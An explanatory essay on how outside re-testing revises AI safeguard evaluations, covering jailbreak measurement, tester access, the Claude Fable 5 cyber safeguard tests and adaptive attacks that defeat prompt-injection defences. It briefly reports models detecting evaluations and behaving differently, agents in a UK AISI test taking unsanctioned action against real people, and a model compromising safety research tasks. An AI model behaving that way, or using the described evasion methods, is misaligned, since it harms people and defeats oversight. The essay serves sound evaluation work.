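# How safety evaluations of deployed AI systems are revised when independent parties re-test them

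## What a safety evaluation claims and what a re-test can change

When a company releases an AI system, it usually publishes a system card, a report on its tests of the system and their results. Many of those tests concern safeguards, the technical measures meant to stop the system from helping someone do harm, such as making a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network. Outside parties later test the same systems, and their results often differ from the developer's.

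An early public case dates from May 2024, when the UK government's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) tested the safeguards of four publicly available language models and found all four "highly vulnerable" to basic attacks. The institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, still recorded a universal jailbreak for every system the institute had tested. A universal jailbreak is a single procedure that defeats the safeguards for most harmful requests in a domain.

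UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations May update* describes the 2024 tests, in which staff asked models openly harmful questions, first plainly and then with an attack. They built one attack for each model, tuned it on a small set of questions and scored it on others. They used only standard queries through the programming interface (API). Most models seldom complied when asked plainly, though one complied with up to 28% of the institute's private questions. Under attack, every model complied at least once in five tries on almost every question. The attacks did not seem to make the answers less accurate, since accuracy on harmless questions about similar subjects did not drop much. Even so, the institute wrote that its work "does not provide any assurance that a model is 'safe' or 'unsafe'". It also identified the models only by colour, so readers could not check a particular developer's claims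 against the results.

That caution, despite such a lopsided result, makes more sense given what the testers had to work with.

### What is under test

A public chatbot consists of a model and any safeguards the developer adds around it. The developer trains the model to refuse some requests (refusal training) and may run classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. The developer may also monitor traffic for abuse and ban accounts. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* distinguishes three kinds of safeguard. System safeguards stop people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour, access safeguards keep out people who would misuse the system, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time.

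Testers rarely evaluate all the safeguards around a deployed model. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that current evaluations concentrate on the model and do not cover access controls or monitoring after release. It recommends that developers report on each major deployment configuration, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms and access tiers, a difference that a single figure for the model hides.

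Evaluators sometimes switch safeguards off on purpose. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should test both before and after they add safety measures. The earlier test shows what the model could do for an attacker if every safeguard failed, and the later one shows whether the safeguards hold. A bad score on the earlier test is not evidence that the public product is easy to misuse. OpenAI (2026) made the same distinction for outside cyber tests, some of which use custom configurations with lowered safeguards.

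A safety evaluation's result holds for one configuration on one date, because a developer can retune a classifier overnight and attackers keep finding new methods. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists reasons to test again, including new forms of access, such as an interface that lets customers train the model further, and newly discovered ways around safeguards. A result also means little without a description of the tester's access: which version they tested, what interface they used, how many attempts they had, which safeguards were on, and what they knew about those safeguards.

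### Jailbreaks and three ways to measure them

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make its safeguards fail, as an attacker would. The red-teamer usually looks for a jailbreak, an input or procedure that gets the system to give help its safeguards should have blocked. A task-specific jailbreak works for only one task. Agents, which are AI systems that browse or run programs for a user, can also be attacked through prompt injection, in which someone tries to turn the agent against its user's purpose by hiding instructions in material it reads.

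Teams define a universal jailbreak differently, so the same jailbreak can count as universal in one evaluation but not in another. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, requires success on at least 75% of a domain's requests. For *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic asked red-teamers for a strategy that works on all eight target queries, where an answer succeeds if it earns at least half the score of an unprotected model. UK AISI looks for answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

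The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, on which the safeguard fails. For example, suppose a tester tries 100 harmful requests once each and gets harmful help with 5 of them, a rate of 5%. A second tester tries each request 20 times and counts a request as successful if any try works. If each request has success chance $p$ on each of $K$ independent tries, the expected rate is $1-(1-p)^K$. With a 5% chance on every try, the second tester's expected rate is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, even though the system has not changed.

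*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a published comparison of two attack methods on the same model, which had success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. The method with the higher rate had 392 responses per request to choose from, while the other had only one. One method may still be more effective than the other, but these two rates can't establish that.

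The time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak measures the effort required to break a system. If a skilled red-teamer needs 3 hours to break the January version and 12 hours to break the June version, the effort has risen fourfold. If the same person gives up on the September version after 40 hours without breaking it, the result is null, meaning that the tester found no failure. It is also censored, meaning that the test stopped before the system failed and so gives only a lower bound. The result should be recorded as "more than 40 hours", since the true figure might be 41 hours or 4,000.

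The time it takes to develop a jailbreak is arguably closer than an attack success rate to what a defender wants to know, since real attackers can keep trying. But that time depends heavily on the attacker, and a red-teamer with a collection of old jailbreaks starts well ahead of one without. In Anthropic's protocol, the participants also reported their development time themselves.

The third measure is the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 different attacks at $2 each and 4 turn out to be universal. The tester spent $2,000 to find four, so the average cost is $500. If none works, the tester cannot conclude that the cost is more than $2,000. Zero successes in 1,000 attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of nearly 0.3%, and at that rate an attacker would spend about $670 on average to find the first universal jailbreak.

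In July 2026, Timm and colleagues put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only lower bounds for those models. They also give a version of the measure that corrects for near-duplicates, since ten slight variants of one technique amount to one weakness. The main limit, which they acknowledge, is that the estimate assumes an attacker who already has their tools, so it is better for ranking systems than for predicting what an attack would cost. They also left out adaptive attacks, which an attacker adjusts to the particular defence, so their failure to find a universal jailbreak for two of the models does not show that those models resist such attacks.

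### Who the outside testers are

Government institutes such as UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, are publicly funded and set their own priorities, but they need a developer's cooperation to get more than public access to its models. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes (NAAIMES, 2026). An institute can publish its findings but may withhold the names of the models it tested, as UK AISI did in 2024.

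Contracted firms and non-profits work under terms that the developer offers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes these terms in unusual detail. OpenAI invites the testers and offers all of them compensation, either direct payment or free use of its models, though some decline it. No payment depends on the result. The testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Under the contract excerpts in the document, the outputs of an unreleased model are confidential. Public reports that passed this review cover several topics that sound critical, including deception and offensive cyber capability, but readers cannot tell what the review removed.

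Bounty hunters earn a reward for each failure that the company accepts under its own rules. Under OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, for example, a prompt injection must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. A hunter who finds no failures, even after a month of searching, normally has nothing to submit.

Academics and independent research groups choose their own questions and mostly test what any customer can buy. They can publish without asking, although Timm and colleagues showed the companies an unredacted version first and removed operational details from the public one. Funding is their weak point. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, made the case for independent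 testing in a keynote summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, saying that at present "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Rival developers, who have the skill and the budget but also an obvious stake in the results, occasionally test each other's models.

These arrangements affect which results the public sees. They can create selection effects, which are patterns caused by which systems, testers or results enter the record rather than by how the systems behave. If bounty hunters report only successful attacks and contracted testers need approval to publish, the public record could overstate risk where it relies on bounties and understate it where it relies on contracted tests.

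### Four outcomes of a re-test

Suppose a system card gives an attack success rate of 2%, and an outside party tests the system again. Most obviously, the new tester could get a different rate, such as 30%.

A re-test may also leave the 2% standing but narrow the claim's scope. For example, the figure might be right for biology requests in the consumer app but not hold for cyber requests, or for the same model on another company's platform. Readers could then no longer assume that the 2% describes the whole system.

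A re-test can also support the original claim by adding evidence for it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists confirmation among the purposes of outside assessment. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the tester tried to find a failure. In the FAR.AI study, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each withstood 1,500 attacks, and even after that many, the team reports only greater robustness against common attacks.

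The remaining outcome is that the developer fixes a jailbreak the tester reported, so that both the original figure and the re-test figure describe a system the developer no longer offers. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI credits work by CAISI and UK AISI with concrete improvements to its systems. A changed system needs a fresh test in every domain. When Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.3 with its successor, Grok 4.5, attacks put together by a human expert produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older model and none on the newer. In each of the other four domains, though, they found about as many universal jailbreaks on the newer model as on the older one, or more. If anyone can download a model's weights, the developer cannot patch the copies it does not host.

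### When a worse result refutes the first

A worse figure in a re-test usually does not prove that the first figure was false. For a meaningful comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues require that both figures estimate the same quantity and that each be a valid measurement of it. Comparing a result from one try per request with a result from twenty fails the first condition, just as comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would.

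The condition about validity concerns the judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as a success for the attacker. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected reported rate is then

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The reported rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge's mix of missed cases and false alarms differs between the systems. Even careful work has this problem. Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels and found that it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses. With those error rates, a true rate of 50% would be reported as about 39%.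 A later team with a perfect judge would report a rate about 11 points higher, even though both teams were honest.

The effort testers put in matters at least as much. In one study of Grok 4.5, Timm and colleagues assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and 63 were universal in at least one domain. One experienced red-teamer built 500 attacks from the same parts, and 385 met that standard. Test conditions can also matter, because some models show evaluation awareness, meaning they detect that they are being tested, and this may change how they behave.

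A re-test can still refute a developer's claim. If a company asserts that no universal jailbreak exists for its system, one working example on that system disproves the claim, however much effort it took to find. A reported rate is harder to refute, because the second tester has to use the same configuration, requests, number of tries and standard of success, and get a result that differs by more than chance would explain. The published record often lacks the detail needed to do this. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the jailbreak literature and found that definitions of the attack success rate were frequently ambiguous. A claim such as "robust safeguards", with no number or threshold attached, is hard to refute or confirm until the developer says what would count as a failure.

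## What outside testers are allowed to see and do

A developer that invites outsiders to test its system also decides how much access to give them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access by how much of the system the tester can see. With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the tester inspect the whole model, including its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and train it further. Outside-the-box access provides information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the system.

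Most outside tests of safeguards are black-box, but their conditions differ greatly. A volunteer typing into a web page and a team running thousands of automated conversations both have black-box access.

The tests of Claude Fable 5 before its release on 9 June 2026 show how much testing conditions can vary. Fable 5 runs on the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners, but has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two describes a two-stage cyber safeguard. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. A classifier then examines whatever the probe flags and helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests.

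### Which system the tester gets

Testers do not always get the system that customers will use. In the public bounty for Fable 5's cyber safeguards, participants attacked Opus 4.8 protected by similar safeguards. The classifier was the same, but the probe was different because each probe works only with one model's internal activity. If the Opus 4.8 probe was weaker than Fable 5's, the bounty made Fable 5 look easier to break than it was; if it was stronger, the bounty made Fable 5 look safer than it was. Anthropic acknowledges that the two systems are not identical but believes they are similar.

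Results from an earlier version can also be misleading. Trajectory Labs, one of the firms that tested the safeguards for Anthropic, developed a jailbreak on an earlier version and needed five days to adapt it to the launch configuration. If the firm had tested only the earlier version, its result would have made the final product look weaker than it was. A test that finds no weaknesses in an early version also cannot rule out one that a later change introduced.

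Some testers can also switch safeguards off, which usually makes the system look more dangerous. For example, ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 reached more than 10 of the benchmark's 16 markers of progress on average. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at the same benchmark, but the benchmark does not involve trying to evade safeguards, so this result covers only people who don't try to. A tester who sees only the finished product has trouble separating what the model can do from what its safeguards block and, as Casper and colleagues point out, cannot study its filters separately. Such a tester may not discover that a model behind one strong filter would readily help an attacker who got past it.

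*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how safeguards complicated independent evaluators' attempts to measure what Fable 5 could do. When the safeguards flagged a request sent through the API, the evaluator got a refusal and could either count the task as a failure or let Opus 4.8 try it. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company that tested Fable 5 before launch, recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index, so the resulting score partly reflects Opus 4.8's performance.

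Handing out unprotected models freely is a safety risk. UK AISI runs some cyber tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. In July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during one of these tests. Its *Incident Report* describes agents that took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

### Attempts, retries and time

Testers with API access are more likely to find a failure, mainly because they can automate their attempts, and a program can make thousands in the time a person needs for a few. Participants in the Fable 5 bounties had no API access to the model and worked in an online arena run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. They could write the model's standing instructions and connect extra tools, including other AI models, but Anthropic acknowledges that the arena ruled out highly automated attacks.

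The ability to go back after a block matters most on long tasks. Suppose a task takes ten steps and each step has an even chance of passing the safeguards. If every block sends the attacker back to the beginning, getting through all ten will take about 2,000 steps on average. If the attacker can return to the point just before the block and try again, it will take about 20. Real safeguards are less regular, since a classifier may become more likely to block as a conversation goes on. Still, a tester who can't rewind will tend to report a stronger safeguard than one who can. Anthropic's own automated red-teamer could rewind, but the bounty participants couldn't.

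Extra time can only add to the failures a tester finds in an unchanged system, because earlier findings still count. UK AISI's red-teamers found a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours of getting access to Fable 5's safeguards, and about two days later they had extended it to some longer tasks. If they had stopped on the first evening, they would have reported a much narrower failure.

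### What testers know and what they may publish

A tester who knows how a safeguard works can usually break it more easily by concentrating on its weakest part. Casper and colleagues add that when outsiders know what the developer has already tested, they can look elsewhere. But a developer that knows the tester's questions in advance can get a better result by training the model to handle those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

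A tester also needs to know what the safeguard is supposed to stop. After Anthropic made Fable 5 available again in July, following a suspension, it published a detailed list of the cyber uses it wants the classifiers to block and to allow. Without such a list, a tester may report a permitted answer as a jailbreak and make the safeguards look worse than they are.

Access to a model's internals allows stronger attacks, because a tester with the weights can calculate rather than guess which changes to an input bring the model closer to failing. In research on image recognition, these attacks are much more effective than unguided search, although they are harder to carry out on text. An ordinary customer may be unable to use an attack that depends on the weights, so it can make the product look more vulnerable than it is. But attacks developed on one model sometimes work on another. According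 to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed on an open model.

The right to publish affects what readers learn about a tester's findings, but not the findings themselves. Anthropic printed UK AISI's findings on Fable 5, including the unfavourable ones, in the institute's own words. It summarised the private firms' findings itself and did not name one of its partners, so readers can't ask that partner for details or judge its skill. The summaries still include several safeguard failures.

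### The case for deeper access, and the case against

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs, so queries can show that a failure exists but can't guarantee that none does. Testers also have to guess which inputs are worth trying, so they tend to miss failures unlike those they already know about. White-box methods find different failures, including ones triggered by text that looks like gibberish, which a human red-teamer would be very unlikely to write.

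There is a separate argument for letting auditors train the model further. A developer's safety training may suppress a harmful ability without removing it, and a small amount of extra training can bring it back. An auditor who can only send queries may miss the ability. This matters most if someone could steal the weights or if the developer lets customers train the model.

The paper's most ambitious claim is that internal access could provide evidence that a failure is absent. For example, an auditor who can only query a model can look for cases where it panders to users' politics and, at best, find none. Showing that the model's internal activity contains no trace of whether the user is conservative or liberal would be better evidence that it doesn't pander. I expect this to be the hardest benefit of internal access to achieve, and the paper concedes that the methods are imperfect and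 that thorough analysis of large models is an open problem.

Casper and colleagues also warn that a weak audit can do harm by giving regulators and the public more confidence than the evidence justifies.

Developers have several reasons to limit access. An auditor could leak the weights or other secrets, which would hurt the company and could let someone misuse a dangerous model. An audit might also expose poor performance, vulnerabilities or careless risk management, which would damage the company's reputation and possibly make it legally liable.

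Casper and colleagues think developers can manage the risk of leaks. A developer could keep the weights in-house by running the auditor's analyses on its own servers, or it could host auditors on site, as nuclear facilities host inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Financial auditors already handle confidential material under contracts and professional rules. But some kinds of internal information would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, and in 2024 nobody had worked out how to build an interface that was flexible, comprehensive and secure. These measures also don't protect developers from embarrassment or liability when an audit finds problems, which helps explain why Casper and colleagues expect developers to keep limiting access unless the law requires more.

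*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs. Black-box tests give concrete evidence about a particular system, reflect how it would behave in practice, work on any type of model and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The paper leaves open when an audit needs stronger access, so the two papers disagree less than it might seem.

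A black-box test of a commercial product's safeguards puts the tester in roughly the attacker's position. This is an advantage only if testers can do at least as much as a real attacker could, and in the Fable 5 bounties they could do less. Any developer could use Fable 5 through the API on launch day, but bounty participants had no API access. Customers do face an obstacle that bounty participants presumably don't, because an AI company may investigate and ban an account that keeps attacking its safeguards.

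### The tests of Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards

For most of these tests, Anthropic used a set of realistic offensive tasks, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and developing ransomware. It chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it unblocked "most or all cyber tasks", but gave no numerical threshold. The table shows the results Anthropic reported.

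| Tester | Access | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards; free choice of methods | A few hours, then about two more days; testing continued after release | A jailbreak for single cyber questions within hours; later, some multi-step agentic work; no reliable completion of long tasks |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards; online arena, no API, no rewinding | About 100,000 attempts by 5 June; roughly 1,000 hours by Anthropic's estimate | No universal jailbreak; two task-specific jailbreaks on simpler tasks |
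| Private bounty | Fable 5, for verified participants; same arena and limits | 2,000 submissions; hours not stated | No successful jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards, first in an earlier version | Five days adapting one jailbreak to the launch version; about five days on a published technique | One jailbreak that led to the exploitation of a Firefox vulnerability; others on simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
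| 10a Labs | One ransomware task; exact target not stated | About 20 hours with established techniques | No successful jailbreak |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards; a set of example tasks | Not stated | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests; no task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards; free choice of methods | 30 public jailbreak techniques; hours not stated | Fable 5 complied with 0% of harmful single-turn requests |
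| Anthropic's automated red-teamer | Fable 5; up to 400 turns per run, with rewinding and restarts | Number of runs not stated | 5% of short tasks completed, against 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that the bounty had produced "no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". The system card gives a less definite figure, "on the order of" 1,000 hours, which Anthropic inferred from the number of attempts. Those hours come from the public bounty, which targeted Opus 4.8. The private bounty targeted Fable 5, but it received only one submission for every 50 attempts in the public one. Anthropic attributes the low volume to its verification requirements and the programme's short duration.

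Anthropic estimates that the average attempt in the public bounty took 36 seconds. This suggests that many attempts were quick, though a few could have been long and serious. Anthropic doesn't say how many people took part. Five specialists who each spend 200 hours on a safeguard will probably learn more about it than 1,000 people who each spend an hour.

The headline also covers only universal jailbreaks, so it leaves out the two task-specific ones from the bounty. Trajectory Labs found a more serious failure when its jailbreak got Opus 4.8, running behind Fable 5's safeguards, to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox. Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting the jailbreak, but that excludes the original development, so the total time is unknown. The body of the announcement doesn't mention this jailbreak, though it does disclose, right after the bounty result, that UK AISI had made progress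 towards a universal jailbreak.

UK AISI and the unnamed partner reached very different results on what seems to have been the same configuration. Both had the launch version of the safeguards, could test as they wished, and tried single questions about cyberattacks. The partner used 30 public techniques and got no harmful answers, while UK AISI's red-teamers developed their own jailbreak within hours. Access probably explains little of this difference. Skill and the choice of attack are likelier causes, though the teams' questions may also have differed in difficulty.

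Anthropic's automated red-teamer completed 5% of its tasks on Fable 5, while nobody in the private bounty completed any. Access may explain some of this gap, because the red-teamer could rewind and make attempts automatically. But its tasks were short, and Anthropic describes some as no harder than encrypting files on a remote server, so easier tasks could explain the gap just as well. To isolate the effect of rewinding, Anthropic would have to give the same testers the same tasks with and without it.

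The comparison between models is more reliable, because Anthropic ran the same automated red-teamer against each. SC Media gives more precise figures of 5.4% for Fable 5 and 56.6% for Opus 4.8. The gap is good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were harder for that red-teamer to break. It may overstate the improvement against other attackers, since Anthropic developed the red-teamer while improving its classifiers and trained those classifiers partly on attacks from internal automated red-teamers.

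Readers can't use the table to rank the testers or to work out how much each kind of access matters, because the testers also differed in skill, tasks and time. UK AISI similarly warned that the time and effort behind its interim result were "not a measure of the relative robustness" of Fable 5's safeguards, because it had a short testing window and had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks. Finding a first jailbreak in a few hours therefore doesn't show that Fable 5 was weaker than a model that took UK AISI longer. A failed attempt, such as the 20 hours 10a Labs spent without finding a jailbreak, sets only a lower limit on the effort needed to find one.

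Anthropic concluded that breaking the safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", and said it expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The bounties support the first claim for people attacking by hand in an arena. The evidence on expert attacks was still incomplete at launch. UK AISI had partial success after roughly two days and was still working on the long tasks that concerned Anthropic most.

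### Results that outsiders cannot reproduce

Outside testers may be unable to repeat a test even when it is described in detail. Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, compared the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks or proprietary methods, and others require large amounts of computing power or configurations that the public API doesn't offer.

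Anthropic ran its cyber capability tests on Mythos 5 with the safeguards off, a configuration that ordinary customers cannot get. An outsider who ran the same tests on Fable 5 would mostly measure the safeguards, or Opus 4.8. Outsiders would also struggle to reproduce Anthropic's automated red-teamer, which is built on a "helpful-only" version of Opus 4.7, one without the usual training to refuse. They could build a similar attacker, but if it succeeded on 15% of tasks instead of 5%, nobody could tell whether the safeguards had weakened or the new attacker was better.

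Simula found the same limits on reproducibility across the industry, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about comparisons with competitors and about test material that had leaked into training data. But it objected that Anthropic reported declines quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. For example, UK AISI found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks.

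Simula also criticised a background measure that lowered the model's performance on some advanced tasks without notifying users. An outside tester who didn't know about the measure would have attributed the lower score to the model. The measure appears to be the safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop rival AI models. Anthropic changed that safeguard within two days of launch so that an Opus model takes over instead. Results from before and after the change may therefore differ, even though the product kept its name.

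Anthropic has since committed, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), to giving designated US government partners earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, with its own technical staff working alongside the evaluators. Other researchers can now submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 for Anthropic to review through a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

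## Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A tester with generous access can still run a weak test by using only attacks that the developer has already prepared for. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which first appeared in January 2025, shows how much difference this makes. CAISI tested agents built on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet for prompt injection, which it calls agent hijacking. It used AgentDojo, a public test set from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out an instruction planted by the attacker while doing an ordinary task for its user.

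The upgraded Sonnet was among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's own attacks, the strongest of which succeeded only 11% of the time. CAISI staff and red-teamers from UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model, using a random subset of the office tasks, and measured their success on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in AgentDojo's other three environments.

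Both figures can be correct, because the 11% describes how the model handled attacks that existed before it did, while the 81% describes how it handled attacks by people who had studied it. A company deciding whether to let an agent read its email needs a measurement more like the second.

### Why scores on known attacks come out low

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 known attacks and trains a filter until it blocks 990 of them. The attack success rate on the list is 1%. A real attacker tries things until one works and then reuses it, rather than drawing at random from the list. If she finds a single attack that works on every request, her success rate is 100%, while the success rate on the list is still 1%.

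Let $s(a)$ be the success rate of attack $a$, $L$ the developer's list and $A$ everything an attacker could send. The developer measures an average over the list, while a patient attacker approaches a maximum over everything:

$$\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{a\in L}s(a)\qquad\text{as against}\qquad\max_{a\in A}s(a).$$

Training can reduce the average success rate of a fixed list of attacks to zero without reducing the success rate of the best attack an adaptive attacker can find. A developer who tests several defences on the same list and picks the one that scores best will tend to overstate its strength further.

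*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) explains why relying on fixed examples is a bigger problem in security than elsewhere in machine learning. A speech recogniser that has learned only the common accents is still useful, because most future speakers will have those accents. An attacker, however, looks for inputs that don't resemble the training examples. Fixed lists of attacks also become outdated, since they usually consist of attacks that worked on some earlier model.

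A later competition gives another reason to distrust old lists of attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest, hosted by Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. The attackers succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones, but not the other way around. A list of attacks developed against less resistant models will therefore tend to make a more resistant model look safer than it is.

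Researchers had already met this problem in image recognition. Slight changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and many teams published defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner circumvented a number of them in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), and Tramèr and colleagues returned to the problem in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). According to Nasr and colleagues, whose team includes Carlini and Tramèr, variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences from leading conferences. Training on attacks gave real protection only when developers kept generating new attacks against the model during training, and then only against the range of attacks they generated.

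### Twelve defences attacked again

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, applied the same approach to twelve defences for language models in October 2025. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

Three of the defences (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO) change the instructions the model receives. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model further on examples of attacks. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate classifiers that screen text for attacks. Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

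MetaSecAlign's developers originally reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time. Data Sentinel's developers reported that it missed almost none of the attacks they tried, including some meant to be adaptive. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) list StruQ, PromptGuard and Spotlighting among the defences with near-zero reported attack success rates on fixed benchmarks, in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*.

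The team used four kinds of attacker: gradient-based methods, which need access to the model's internals; reinforcement learning, in which a language model learns to attack by trial and error; automated search; and people. The reinforcement-learning attacker had 32 sessions of five attempts on each test case, and it received the methodology section of the paper describing the defence. The search could make up to 800 queries per case. When attacking filters, it also had access to their confidence scores. The human attackers took part in an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

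Nasr and colleagues deliberately made these budgets generous because they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how large a budget it takes to break. They chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed against each defence, so their results don't rank the defences.

The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO, 100% against Circuit Breakers and every case the team tried against StruQ. The search raised the success rate against MetaSecAlign from the reported 2% to 96%. The attacker could make a model defended by Data Sentinel do a different task from the one its user had set, with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

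The team tested the other seven defences with both a fixed attack from AgentDojo and its own search on 80 AgentDojo cases. The table gives the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. The last column is the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

| Added defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
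|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

PIGuard and MELON are the clearest examples of defences that work well only against known attacks. Both stopped the fixed attack in every case, but the search succeeded against each of them in most cases. PIGuard was the most resistant defence, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it.

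The other rows are less dramatic than the paper's headline. With Spotlighting, the fixed attack worked almost as often as it did with no defence. Nasr and colleagues mention fixed-attack rates as low as 1% for the prompting defences, but that figure matches a test of Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained against prompt injection, where the attack succeeded only 5% of the time without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, the success rate rose from 30% with the fixed attack to 100% with the adaptive one, so most of the rise for Spotlighting comes from a stronger attacker rather than from overfitting to a list of known attacks.

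The fixed attack never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, but the search succeeded on 75% of cases. Adding Spotlighting reduced that to 47%. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that prompting defences "offer no robustness improvement" over an undefended model, although results varied a lot between runs of the search and the team ran it only once per case. The team expects a larger budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini too, but didn't test this.

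Tests of MELON also measured how much an attacker gains from studying a defence. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and in 95% when the attacker knew its full design. Most of the attack's success therefore came from persistence, and knowing the design added 19 percentage points.

Automated attackers can also raise their scores in ways that reveal nothing about the defence. The reinforcement-learning attacker did this in the StruQ test, and the team checked every successful attack by hand to keep such cases out of the final figures.

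### People against automated attackers

Nasr and colleagues could compare people with the automated search on 29 combinations of model, defence and task. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%.

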